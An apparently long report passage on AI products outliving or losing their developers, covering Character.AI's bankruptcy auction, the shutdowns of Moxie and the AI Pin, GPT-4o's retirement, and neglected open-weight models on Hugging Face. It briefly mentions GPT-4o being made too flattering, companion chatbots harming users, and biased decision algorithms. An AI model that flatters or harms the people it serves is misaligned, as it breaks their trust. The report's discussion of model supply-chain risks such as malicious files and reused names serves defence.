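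Disney agreed to offer jobs to at least 60 of Character.AI's approximately 86 employees. It budgeted roughly $180 million for their pay over three years and another $30 million in bonuses for staying. Сизов (2026), in *Disney хоче найняти більшість працівників збанкрутілого стартапу Character.AI*, reports from a court filing that the great majority of those offered jobs had accepted. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology, about a ninth of what it budgeted for pay.

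But Disney is not buying the app, so many of the people who know how its age checks and filters work, and where they have failed, are going to a company that will have no responsibility for them. The first contract for the app's sale required the buyer to hire only one employee, Character.AI's top lawyer, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The buyer may also hire some of the remaining staff or pay others to help. Argo's owners also divided its staff and technology, but Argo's driverless cars had stopped running. Character.AI's new owner would need to maintain a working service from its first day.

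### How a section 363 sale works

Character.AI filed under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. Section 363 lets a company sell assets with the court's permission before agreeing on a full plan to repay its creditors. A quick sale can preserve value that would otherwise disappear as customers and staff leave.

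The seller usually starts by finding a first bidder, known as a stalking horse, whose offer sets a minimum for the auction. Disney took this role for the technology licence under an agreement dated 13 October. On 14 November, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed in Delaware the day before, as the stalking horse for the app and the user data. The company offered $10 million in cash, agreed to take on certain liabilities, and would receive a $350,000 "break-up fee" if another bidder won, as Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Such fees compensate a first bidder for preparing an offer that others can beat.

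The court also has to approve bidding procedures, the rules and deadlines for the auction. The states objected to Character.AI's procedures on 23 October. Judge Brendan Shannon indicated a week later that the court would overrule the objections, and the order followed on 4 November. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) gave rival bidders until 24 November to make an offer and set the auction for 1 December.

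At the auction, the seller can accept a higher "or otherwise better" offer, so it does not have to take the highest cash bid and could, in principle, favor a buyer for its safety plans. But a seller in bankruptcy has to get value for its creditors, who gain little from safer chatbots unless safety affects the price or the chance of court approval.

Finally, the judge hears objections and decides whether to approve the sale. Character.AI is asking to sell its assets "free and clear" of other people's claims. With some exceptions, its creditors could then seek payment only from the sale proceeds, not from the buyer.

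The auction took place 50 days after the bankruptcy filing. By comparison, the company took more than a year after Garcia's lawsuit to end open-ended chat for minors. When Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs as a first bidder, the procedures allowed four days for objections. Regulators with unresolved concerns had to intervene before they finished investigating. The states gave the speed of bankruptcy cases as one reason for their first notice to the court.

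The court did respond to some concerns. At the states' urging, it ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who assesses how a sale would affect people's personal information. It also refused to let Smirks and Pangs keep its backer secret, which Character.AI had requested, arguing that disclosure could reveal the backer's investment strategy. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge approved the first bid on condition that the company name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The ombudsman and the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog then withdrew their objections to that bidder. Naming an investor is much easier for the buyer than changing the product, so this success is weak evidence about whether the court will impose safety conditions.

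### Nine conditions and a contract without them

On 14 October the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice setting out nine conditions for any buyer. They reserved the right to object later but did not object to a particular sale.

Five of the conditions mainly concern safety. The buyer would have to check ages using more than a self-declared birth date, restrict minors' open-ended chats, and remove characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or lawyers. It would also have to provide safeguards for users in crisis and stop misleading people about how safe the service is and whether its characters are human.

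The other four mainly concern privacy. The buyer would have to run a privacy programme and offer advertising opt-outs that apply to a user's whole account, not just one device. It could train models on chats only in ways that users and parents had validly consented to. All users would have a chance to delete their data before any sale.

Three weeks later, Character.AI filed a 48-page draft contract for the assets Disney was not taking. The draft contains none of the nine conditions, Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The contract leaves the price and the list of assets blank, transfers the purchased assets "as is", and gives the buyer almost no right to complain after the sale closes.

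An "as is" sale affects who pays for problems the buyer discovers later, but the buyer must still obey the law once it runs the service. If the new owner found that the age checks had missed a million children, it would probably have to pay for better checks itself and could not easily recover the cost from Character.AI. A careful bidder would offer less to allow for this, but a bidder that expected to spend little on repairs could afford to offer more.

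The draft also excludes investigations and objections by state attorneys general from its definition of a "material adverse effect", the contract's test for a serious problem on the seller's side. The exclusion makes the sale more certain for creditors, because a new investigation would not by itself meet the test. It also shows that the lawyers had the states' concerns in mind when they wrote the contract.

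The omission of the conditions matters less because the draft was a template for bidders, and the judge can still put safety and privacy terms in the order approving the sale. But a condition that appears in neither document would depend on existing law or the buyer's goodwill.

In late November, 42 attorneys general objected to the contract with Smirks and Pangs. They said it did not require the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policy and would let the buyer resell users' data and ignore their deletion requests. They asked the court to reject Smirks and Pangs as first bidder and to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale. They also complained that Character.AI had told bidders about its safety failures and possible legal trouble without giving the same information to the court, the states or users.

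That last complaint matters for iterative deployment. The company was right to tell the bidders what went wrong, because a successor needs to know. But the losing bidders would have little use for the information, and other chatbot developers, who could apply it, would not receive it. The states could have used it to decide which safeguards to request.

Privacy and safety can also conflict in a sale like this. Each user's chats are stored with a profile, an IP address and, if the company flagged the user, a risk score. The states object to selling such records, which include conversations about self-harm and eating disorders. The same records could help a successor identify which characters harmed users and test whether a repair would have prevented the harm. Deleting all the records would protect users from their misuse but remove some of the best evidence of past failures. A regulator or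 an approved research group could hold a restricted copy for safety testing, while the commercial buyer received much less data.

Character.AI has disclosed that it trains its models on users' interactions, and Jones points out that deleting the chats would not necessarily remove what a model had learned from them. The states asked the court to also exclude models trained on sensitive data. They cited earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had ordered companies to destroy models. In 2022, for example, it ordered WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy models built on data they had collected from children under 13 through Kurbo's programme.

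Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how Character.AI built its models. The company told its proposed buyer that it had records of where the training data came from and which consents applied, so the court would have something to check. But at the rate Character.AI reported, a month's delay would cost about a third of the cash the app eventually fetched, and the engineers might leave in the meantime. A judge might reasonably accept that cost for a short check, but a long investigation could use up most of the sale price.

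### The auction

Smirks and Pangs won the app with a bid of "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration", according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Some press reports gave a lower figure because they counted only the cash. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash at $24.7 million, which leaves more than $7 million in other forms. The buyer's opening offer had included taking on some of the company's liabilities, which may account for part of the difference.

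The buyer would receive the website, the mobile apps, the brand, the AI models, 58 contracts for servers and other infrastructure, and the data of adult users. Immersive Holdings would be entitled to buy the platform if this sale failed. Disney won its licence for $20 million. The licence is permanent but does not cover the app or users' chat histories. It is also not exclusive, so Smirks and Pangs could use the same technology.

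Character.AI also announced that it would not give Smirks and Pangs the accounts or data of users it had identified as under 18. This would largely meet one of the states' main demands, but it would not cover children whom the company had recorded as adults, and the announcement does not mention removing what the models learned from minors' chats. A 15-year-old whose account was not transferred in December could also open a new one in January with a false birth date, and detecting this would depend on the new owner's age checks.

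If the court approves both sales, the company expects to complete them around 31 December.

### Which promises would bind the buyer

Character.AI says that Smirks and Pangs will keep the platform running and that user data is being transferred so that users can keep their characters and conversations. It denies that this is a sale of user data to a data buyer. Colin Adams, the chief executive, said the new owner was "committed to upholding" the company's safety standards. The states reply that the contract they examined did not require the new owner to do so.

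Not all of these commitments have the same force.

| Promise or duty | Source | Would it bind the buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave under-18 accounts and their data out of the sale | Sale terms, as Character.AI describes them | Yes, if the court approves those terms, but only for accounts identified as under 18 |
| Maintain high standards of safety and privacy | Character.AI's announcement | No, it is only a statement |
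| Keep under-18s out of open-ended chats | Character.AI's voluntary policy | No, though other laws may restrict such chats |
| Not sell personal information for money | Character.AI's privacy policy | In dispute; the states said the buyer's contract did not require it to follow the policy |
| Meet the states' nine conditions | The states' notice to the court | Only where the sale order or existing law requires it |
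| Obey child privacy, consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws | Federal and state law | Yes, whatever the contract leaves out |

The privacy policy may protect users less than the states suggest. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the policy said "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". But that wording may not prevent the company from transferring data along with the whole business. Bot Mutiny points out that the privacy safeguard in bankruptcy law applies only where a company has promised not to transfer users' data, and that Character.AI's policy made no such promise. The states also rely on laws that do not depend on the policy. Under federal law, for example, a company needs verified parental permission before sharing the personal information of a child under 13.

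The company has a good argument that a sale serves adult users better than a shutdown. Users would keep conversations and characters that may matter a great deal to them, and people can be badly upset when a companion app closes without warning. The buyer would also have some reason to keep the service safe, because more deaths or lawsuits could destroy the brand, which is part of what it would be paying for.

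But that incentive was not enough for Character.AI even when investors valued it at $1 billion and it had more to lose. The $24.7 million in cash would cover about three months of the company's recent losses, so the new owner will have to cut costs, raise revenue or put in much more money. Employing fewer people would cut costs, but the jobs lost might include reviewing flagged chats or testing the age checks. Relaxing restrictions on teenagers could bring back users. Nobody has reported that Smirks and Pangs plans to do either, and Octave may be prepared to fund the service properly. But the states are right that a voluntary restriction "could be rolled back at any time".

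The evidence so far favors the company on keeping the service available and the states on keeping it safe. The states sometimes overstate their case by saying that nothing would limit the buyer, since their own laws would apply to it. But the states could act only once the buyer broke those laws, perhaps after more users had been harmed. A duty imposed on the buyer in the sale order would be clear from the start, and the court could enforce it.

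A hosted system can keep running after its operator fails, so the simple model's s (the chance that a product stays in use with nobody to fix it) may not be close to zero here. Before a buyer for the app appeared, Character.AI seemed likely to wind down, which would have ended the hazards along with the service. The auction makes the service likely to continue. If the buyer hires capable staff and has a duty to make repairs, s stays low. If the buyer keeps only the servers and the lawyer, nobody may be able to repair the service.

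Judge Shannon could reduce that risk without cancelling the sale. The order could require the buyer to keep the ban on open-ended chats for minors, extend it to Stories, employ people who can maintain the age checks, and report to the states before changing any of these safeguards. Each of these terms might lower the price, and the creditors could object. The judge has already overruled the states on the bidding procedures, so the states may have to enforce their conditions separately after the sale.

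## AI devices and apps that were switched off

When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, it warned that it might shut down its service unless a buyer kept it running (Gil, 2026, *Character.AI Files for Bankruptcy Weeks After Disney Hired Its Former CEO*). Other developers of hosted products have shut theirs down. Switching off the servers stops the product from making more errors, which nobody can do with a downloaded model, but it can also harm people who depend on the product.

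When a translation app shuts down, its users may only have to spend a few minutes finding another. The harm can be much worse for someone who has talked to the same AI companion every night for a year.

### Moxie

The American start-up Embodied made Moxie, a talking robot about 35 cm tall, for children aged 5 to 10, particularly those with special social and emotional needs. Moxie cost $799, but it depended on cloud services that Embodied had to keep paying for, as the company told buyers in *Moxie Subscription Plan*.

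In December 2024 Embodied told customers that it was closing. Its *Closing FAQs* attributes the closure to a funding round that collapsed when the lead investor withdrew at the last minute. The company expected its children's robot, Moxie, to stop working within days but could not give a date. Its terms of service allowed it to end the service without notice, so it described the warning as a courtesy. Heise's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt* found no announcement on the company's home pages. Embodied had apparently sent the link directly to existing customers.

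Embodied offered no refunds, but if the company or its assets were sold, it would try to give priority to people who had bought a robot in the previous 30 days, some as Christmas presents. Parents who had borrowed to buy one had to contact the lender about the remaining payments. Warranties, repairs, customer support and the parents' app were ending, and the robot would lose every interactive function without the cloud.

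Embodied said it would delete all personal data when it dissolved, but that if someone bought the company or its services, the data would go to the new owner, who would decide how to use it. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot*, video of the child stayed on the robot, but data derived from the video did not, and recordings of the child's voice went to a Google service for transcription.

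The company also wrote a letter to help parents explain the closure to their children. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) compares the explanation to telling a child that a companion is dying. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes a video in which an owner tells Moxie "I love you", and the robot says it back and asks for a favourite memory to share before they part. The distress is easy to believe from such reports, but they don't show how many children felt it or how long it lasted.

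### How former staff kept some robots working

Embodied told parents in its FAQ that nobody could replicate Moxie's cloud services locally, but former members of its technical team had largely done so within weeks. After customers complained and made suggestions, the company promised software called OpenMoxie that would let a family run the robot from its own computer, according to the announcement quoted in OSnews' *The Moxie child support robot gets new lease on life*. Embodied also planned to publish the source code.

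Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* later announced that the software was ready and that the company's servers would stop by 30 January 2025. Customers therefore had up to seven weeks, rather than the days Embodied had first told them to expect. Each robot had to download a final update from those servers before it could work with OpenMoxie, so many robots would have missed the update if the servers had stopped in mid-December. The rescue depended on former staff being willing to help and on a delay that Embodied had never guaranteed.

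Families also had to install the software themselves, with an online forum and a video for help. The copy of the project's instructions in DeSciL's *OpenMoxie* lists daily missions, reading and exercise among the supported activities, with exceptions among the newer ones. A parent who was not comfortable running a server at home might have had no practical way to use any of these activities.

OpenMoxie reduced the harm of withdrawal by letting the robots keep working, but this gave up the main safety benefit of a shutdown. Embodied said that it would provide no support, updates or patches, and that owners used the software at their own risk. Volunteers could repair the published code, but nobody was obliged to, so a robot running OpenMoxie is an orphaned system as this report uses the term.

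HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug* describes KidFilter, cloud software that checked whether Moxie's conversations stayed on safe topics. Embodied's release notice does not mention KidFilter or any equivalent in OpenMoxie, which is a serious drawback for a children's robot. A family using the robot mainly for set reading sessions might reasonably accept the risk, especially with a parent nearby. It would be harder to accept for a lonely teenager using an open-ended chatbot.

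Kush Taneja started a successor company, Moxie Robots, Inc., in 2025, according to its *About Us* page. According to an FAQ under the company's name, it acquired the rights to the robot and is gradually reactivating existing robots for $39 a month or $348 a year. The company says it received none of the money families paid Embodied, and it disclaims liability for anything Embodied agreed to. About 5% of robots may be ineligible for reactivation because they missed an update in 2022.

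The new company also says that it received no user data, so a reactivated Moxie will not remember the child. This protects families' privacy better than Embodied's FAQ had led them to expect, but it also means the company cannot study old conversations to find out where the robot went wrong. Subscribers at least have a company with staff, income and a commercial reason to make repairs, which OpenMoxie's users lack.

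### The AI Pin and Soulmate

Humane's AI Pin, a voice assistant worn on clothing, stopped working even though its developer had found a rich buyer. In February 2025 HP agreed to pay $116 million for Humane's technology and patents and to hire many of its staff, but it did not take on the pin. Humane gave owners ten days' notice before disconnecting the pins from its servers on 28 February, which ended their calls, messages and AI answers. Humane said it would delete the remaining customer data, and it offered refunds only to people still within the 90-day return period.

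HP wanted Humane's staff and technology but not its customers, as Disney did in the Character.AI sale. Embodied could say it had no money left to run its servers, but HP could have afforded to run Humane's. The pin's owners lost their product because HP chose not to buy that part of the business.

Soulmate, an AI companion app, closed in 2023, and the researcher Jaime Banks studied how its users experienced the loss. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that some users thought of the loss as a technical disappearance or deletion, and others as the loss or death of a person, metaphorically or literally. This shows that users reacted differently, but not how common each reaction was. It also suggests why closure notices are hard to write, since a paragraph about exporting data may be all one user needs but seem callous to another.

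In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) treat vulnerability to closure as a design defect in AI companions. They attribute it to commercial pressure, dependence on servers that someone must keep paying for, and short design cycles that leave little time to plan for closure. Users also have few ways to move a companion to another service. Knox and colleagues expect users who lose a companion to feel grief, anxiety and abandonment, and they warn that losing one used for therapy could contribute to a death. They propose insurance to keep the servers running and contracts that require a developer to release its code.

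The paper by Knox and colleagues sets out hypotheses without testing them, but it has precedents to draw on, including the mourning ceremonies that Japanese owners held for Sony's robot dogs after repairs ended. The paper lists the lack of a natural ending as another harmful trait, because users can feel guilty about leaving a companion that never leaves them. It suggests that designers could build an ending into the product, as with the Tamagotchi virtual pets that found a partner and moved away. A developer could plan such an ending years before it ran out of money.

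### GPT-4o and the solvent developer

Users can suffer a similar loss even when the developer is in no danger of closing. OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it after users objected. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Humane gave its users less notice than that, while Moxie's owners eventually had more time.

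Wu collected 61,846 public posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written from August 2025 to March 2026 by 6,270 accounts. A language model sorted the posts by subject, reason and demand. Users gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o in 22,879 posts. In 37% of these, they cited trust or a continuing relationship with it, and in 28% they argued that nothing else was an adequate replacement. Among posts that included a demand, 46% were calls for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% were calls for access to GPT-4o, and only about 1% were calls for compensation or a similar remedy.

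The hashtag selected people who opposed the retirement, and the average account posted about ten times, so these percentages can't be applied to ChatGPT's users in general. The sorting is also provisional, because Wu has so far compared the reason categories with one human researcher's judgments on 200 posts and has not yet checked the demands the same way. The study is good evidence of what committed opponents argued, but its evidence is weak on how many people the retirement harmed.

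It also reveals a problem for iterative deployment, because a repair that makes a chatbot safer can hurt some of the people it is meant to protect. OpenAI had made fixes to GPT-4o while it was in use. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering, and by September it was sending some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. About a fifth of the posts that contained a demand objected to interventions in the model's behaviour, a category that includes this kind of rerouting. Knox and colleagues had predicted that users might experience a large enough update as the loss of a companion.

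That is a reason to explain repairs and introduce them carefully, but a poor reason to leave a hazard in place. OpenAI listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, so it regarded some of the attachment as a hazard. A developer that reduces such dependence early will do less harm if it later has to close. Unlike Embodied, OpenAI could also restore its product while it listened to complaints, and it did so in August 2025.

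### What a withdrawn system leaves in an institution

Switching off an AI system that makes decisions for an organisation does not reverse those decisions. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that such systems continue to affect institutions after they are withdrawn, and distinguishes six kinds of residue. The institution may lose public trust, have nobody responsible for putting things right, or have staff who no longer know how to do the work without the system. Its records may still contain the system's errors, its procedures may still rely on the system's outputs, and the people the system harmed may still be waiting for a remedy.

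Frimpong's main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019 the tax administration used a self-learning algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent applications, and it treated dual nationality as a risk factor. Frimpong cites a parliamentary inquiry's finding that officials had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, often demanding tens of thousands of euros back. Youth-protection services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases linked to the resulting hardship. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and government reports that year showed fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

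This is strong evidence that harm can outlast a system by years, since a family that lost its home because of a false accusation gained little when the agency stopped using the software. The algorithm was only part of the cause, because officials decided to demand the money and the inquiry condemned the agency's conduct.

There is much less evidence for Frimpong's broader claim that a withdrawn system continues to shape an institution's decisions. In the Dutch case, Frimpong identifies lost trust, unresolved responsibility and unremedied harm. Frimpong does not document the other kinds of residue there, in records, procedures and staff skills, which are the ones that could let a removed system influence new decisions.

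Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool might have supplied that evidence. Between 2014 and 2017 the company developed software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The software learned from past hiring to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Recruiters looked at its recommendations, so they might have come to favour the same kinds of applicants. Frimpong concedes that any lasting influence is an inference, because no independent account describes Amazon's hiring afterwards. Researchers could test for such influence at an institution by checking whether its files still contain the old system's classifications, or by comparing staff decisions before, during and after the system's use.

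Frimpong proposes that organisations withdrawing a system preserve its outputs and decision logs, review incidents and near misses, and name someone responsible for what remains. Frimpong admits that few would volunteer evidence against themselves, and thinks the protocol would need outside enforcement and some protection for honest disclosure. Staffing is a further difficulty for a developer in Embodied's position. Embodied told customers that it would have no staff left even to answer questions, so it could hardly have reviewed several years of incidents.

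### Why closures leave so few records

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, looked for abandoned AI systems in the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. They searched its 2,109 entries for words such as "termination" and "withdrawal" in the field that records the developer's or user's response, and found 143 matches. After they removed cases that did not involve AI and cases where the system had only changed or had come back, 91 remained, or 4.3% of the database.

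The 4.3% figure measures how often this database records that a system was abandoned, not how often organisations abandon AI systems. The database covers systems that caused public trouble, and most AI products never appear in it. Even for the systems it covers, the response field may omit a closure that came long after the incident.

The reasons it records are also unrepresentative. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 cases, and a shortage of money, expertise or other resources to only four. Chappidi and Singh also surveyed practitioners, who described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought should have been abandoned. Resource constraints played a part in nine of those 17. The two sets of cases are not directly comparable, because the survey was small and many of its projects ended before release, but the difference is what one would expect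 if newspapers report scandals more often than budget cuts.

This is a serious gap for anyone studying exits. A researcher who relied on the database might conclude that developers almost never abandon AI systems for lack of money, the reason Embodied gave. Cases that become public are likely to involve an injury, a lawsuit or a distressed group of users. A small firm that closes quietly may leave no record of whether it found a hazard or fixed it before closing.

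Even a public explanation may leave out the safety lesson. Stanford researchers withdrew Alpaca, a language model that critics said produced misinformation, but Chappidi and Singh note that the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it. Both may have been reasons for the withdrawal, but a developer planning a similar model would learn only about the cost from the statement.

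Moxie is unusually well documented for a product from a failed start-up. Anyone can find out why Embodied closed, what it offered its customers and how OpenMoxie works. But neither the closing FAQ nor the release notice describes what went wrong in the robot's conversations with children or reports how often KidFilter missed something. Another toy maker could reuse some of Embodied's software and still discover those faults only when its own customers ran into them.

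## Open-weight models without a maintainer

When Humane disconnected its servers, every AI Pin stopped answering questions. Nobody can shut off every copy of an open-weight model this way, so it will almost certainly stay in use after its publisher closes.

Most people who share these models use Hugging Face, a website that stores them in folders called repositories. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public models there on 28 February 2026. Removing recent models, small ones and those with fewer than two "likes" left only 66,909. A count of neglected models therefore means little without some idea of how many people use them.

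### How copies get beyond the publisher's reach

If a small company publishes a language model and later uploads a version that fixes a fault, anyone who downloaded the original still has the faulty one. The company can see how many downloads there were, but unless it made people register, it doesn't know who downloaded the model and can't send them an update.

The person who downloaded the model may also have fine-tuned it, or trained it further on their own examples. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners for *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), and most of them worked this way. Fine-tuning produces a new set of parameters, so correcting the original model doesn't change the fine-tuned one. To get the correction, the owner has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected original and test the result.

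A programmer may then put the fine-tuned model into an app or a container image, which is a file that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Another company may run this software for customers who don't know which model it uses. To update the model, the programmer has to rebuild the software and the company has to install the new version.

If half the people at each stage adopted the correction, it would reach half of those who use the original model directly, a quarter of those who use a fine-tuned version, and an eighth of those who use an app built on a fine-tuned version. These proportions are invented, but they show how quickly a correction's reach can shrink when several strangers must each act in turn. Waymo avoided this problem because it owned every car it had to repair.

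People also have to know that the fault affects them. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who use them in software. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users traced a model's ancestry further back than its immediate parent, and some found that nobody had documented the original model. About 7% of the invited publishers and 5% of the invited users took part. If those who took part cared more about documentation than those who didn't, the true shares are lower.

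A program that fetches a model from Hugging Face by name gets the latest version by default, so it automatically receives any corrections from a publisher who is still active. Programs that keep their own copy or are set to use one particular version don't receive them.

### Files, behaviour and documentation

A model's files, behaviour or documentation may be faulty, and outsiders can repair some of these much more easily than others.

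Some file formats can hold program code alongside the parameters, and the code may run as soon as someone loads the model. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 common formats. It rated Python's "pickle" format and its relatives as insecure, and Safetensors, a Hugging Face format that holds only numerical data, as secure. A user who finds an old model in an unsafe format can often convert it without changing how it behaves. Deliberately harmful code seems to be rare. Over more than three months, the paper's detection system monitored over 705,000 models and identified 91 as malicious, or about one in 7,700.

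Harmful behaviour is much harder to repair. A chatbot's dangerous medical advice comes from its parameters, so someone has to retrain it or add a filter, then check that the change has not made something else worse. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 159,000 models, in which publishers disclosed the training data for only 14% and gave any information about bias for 18%. Without that information, an outsider who takes over a model has to guess at the cause of a fault. Outsiders can also undo a publisher's safety work, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 repositories associated with the removal of safety guardrails.

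Documentation is the easiest of the three to correct, but it goes out of date as the software around the model changes, even if the model itself doesn't. *Bolo* (2026) tested models with above-average downloads by running them with code copied from Hugging Face's official instructions, and many failed with errors. These failures are inconvenient rather than dangerous, but a publisher would normally post a warning on the same page as the instructions, and a user whose copy works has little reason to visit that page again.

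### Flagged models that people still use

The best evidence on how far faulty models spread concerns security problems in their files. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that scans by the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. Most of the threats involve code that may run when someone loads or uses the model. The researchers searched GitHub, the main website for sharing program code, for the models' exact names. They also searched Hugging Face for public apps that used the flagged models and for models fine-tuned from them.

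| Where the flagged models turned up | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Program code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub repositories that also distribute software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned versions on Hugging Face | 136 | 419 derived models |
| Public apps on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 apps |

Although the warnings were public, 22.1% of the flagged models appeared in at least one GitHub project. Nguyen and colleagues then examined 1,156 non-test program files and found no sign that any developer had checked where a model came from or cleaned it before use. They also found 554 places where a program loaded a model in a way relevant to the flagged fault. In 553 of them, the program omitted or switched off the safeguard, or the loading function did not offer one.

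The totals overstate the danger in some ways. A model's name in a file does not prove that the program ever loads it, and the most common name belonged to a model that Hugging Face uses for testing. The scanner can also be wrong. But the search could not cover private code, where many businesses would use these models.

One sentiment classifier, a small model that labels text as positive or negative, shows how the routes combine. People have downloaded it more than 655,000 times. Protect AI flagged it because loading its file could run arbitrary code, yet Nguyen and colleagues found its name 594 times in 449 repositories. One of these repositories belongs to Activepieces, an automation tool that uses the classifier in a plug-in and ships as container images. The classifier was also running in 82 public apps. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 more models, which accounted for about half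 of all downloads of models derived from flagged ones.

If the classifier's publisher replaced the unsafe file, programs that fetch the latest version by name could receive the new one. The container images would keep the old file until someone rebuilt them. Four of the 24 derived models had already moved to the Safetensors format, and each of the other 20 would need its owner to convert it. If the publisher had left, even the programs that fetch by name would keep receiving the old file.

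Nguyen and colleagues studied flagged models, not abandoned ones, and they did not report how many of the publishers were still active. Their data also came from a single point in time, so they could not tell how many projects had stopped using a model after the warning. But it is reasonable to infer that people keep using abandoned models too. If hundreds of projects still use a model after a public security warning, projects are unlikely to drop one just because its publisher has gone quiet. We can't tell from the study how many abandoned models have serious faults, or whether any have harmed anyone.

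### How much maintenance models receive

*Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (Castaño, Franch and colleagues, 2023) examined the history of more than 380,000 models in November 2023. It classed 83.5% of them as low-maintenance and the rest as high-maintenance, based mainly on the number and frequency of changes and the length of the gaps between them. The median model had three recorded changes and one contributor. The median gap between changes was 27 minutes, while the mean was 52.6 days, so publishers probably made many of the changes while they were still uploading their files. Only about 2.5% of all changes corrected an error, and some of those errors were typos.

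These figures are less bad than they sound, because the method divides models into two groups whatever their condition, and a model that works may not need any changes. Low-maintenance models are also used far less. They averaged 241 downloads each, compared with 11,390 for the others, so although they made up five-sixths of the models, they received only about a tenth of the downloads, which was still some 77 million.

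A later study, *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024), covered more than 50,000 models with over 200,000 recorded changes but only about 1,200 releases. A release is a version that the publisher has marked as stable, usually with notes on what is new. Without one, a user who wants to know whether a fault is gone has to read the individual changes, many of which have descriptions as brief as "update README.md".

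Tools for checking models are also neglected. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) looked at 28 repositories of software that tests how well models cope with unusual or hostile inputs. Five were active in January 2026, one was archived, and 22 had gone at least 180 days without a change. An inactive tool may still work, but anyone who takes over an abandoned model needs to test it and may have to repair the tool first.

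None of this research recorded why a publisher stopped making changes. A firm that closed, a student who graduated and a team that considered its model finished would all look alike in the data.

### When a departed publisher's name becomes available

An exit can also create a new hazard. Programs identify a model on Hugging Face by the publisher's account name and the model's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that after a publisher deleted its account, somebody else could register its name. Software that still used the old name might then download a stranger's model, possibly containing harmful code. This can happen after a closure, or after a sale if the buyer moves the models to its own account and deletes the seller's.

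Saraf and Balassiano, who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, found thousands of open-source projects, some of them popular, that relied on names anyone could claim. They also found that Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still offered customers models from deleted accounts. They confirmed the problem in controlled tests but did not report that any criminal had exploited it. Their employer sells protection against such risks and so has an interest in drawing attention to them, but Zhao and colleagues had listed the reuse of abandoned names among the possible attacks a year earlier.

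Google heard about the problem in February 2025 and now checks daily for models whose publisher's account no longer exists and stops customers from deploying them. Neither Saraf and Balassiano nor SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* mentions a similar change at Microsoft or Hugging Face, and the researchers considered the risk unresolved when they published. Hugging Face has outside security companies scan the models it hosts. These scans may catch harmful code uploaded under a reused name, but they are much less likely to catch a model that simply gives bad answers.

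Saraf and Balassiano advise developers to specify the exact version of a model they want, or to keep their own copy of it. This protects them if a stranger replaces the model, but it also cuts them off from the publisher's corrections. That doesn't matter for an abandoned model, which will get no corrections. If the model is still maintained, somebody has to keep checking for new versions, and the research on maintenance gives little reason to think that many people do. Hugging Face could spare users this choice by never reissuing the name of a deleted account, at least while other people's software still depends on it. This would mainly disadvantage newcomers with a fair claim to the same name.

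### Withdrawn models and slow replacement

A publisher can withdraw a model from a website while staying in business. In August 2024 Runway, a company that makes AI video tools, removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, from Hugging Face. People who had downloaded it kept their copies, and a group with no affiliation to Runway put up a mirror of the original under another name. Programs that had fetched the model from Runway's account needed a small change to use the mirror. The mirror had the same parameters as the original, so it kept any harmful behaviour too.

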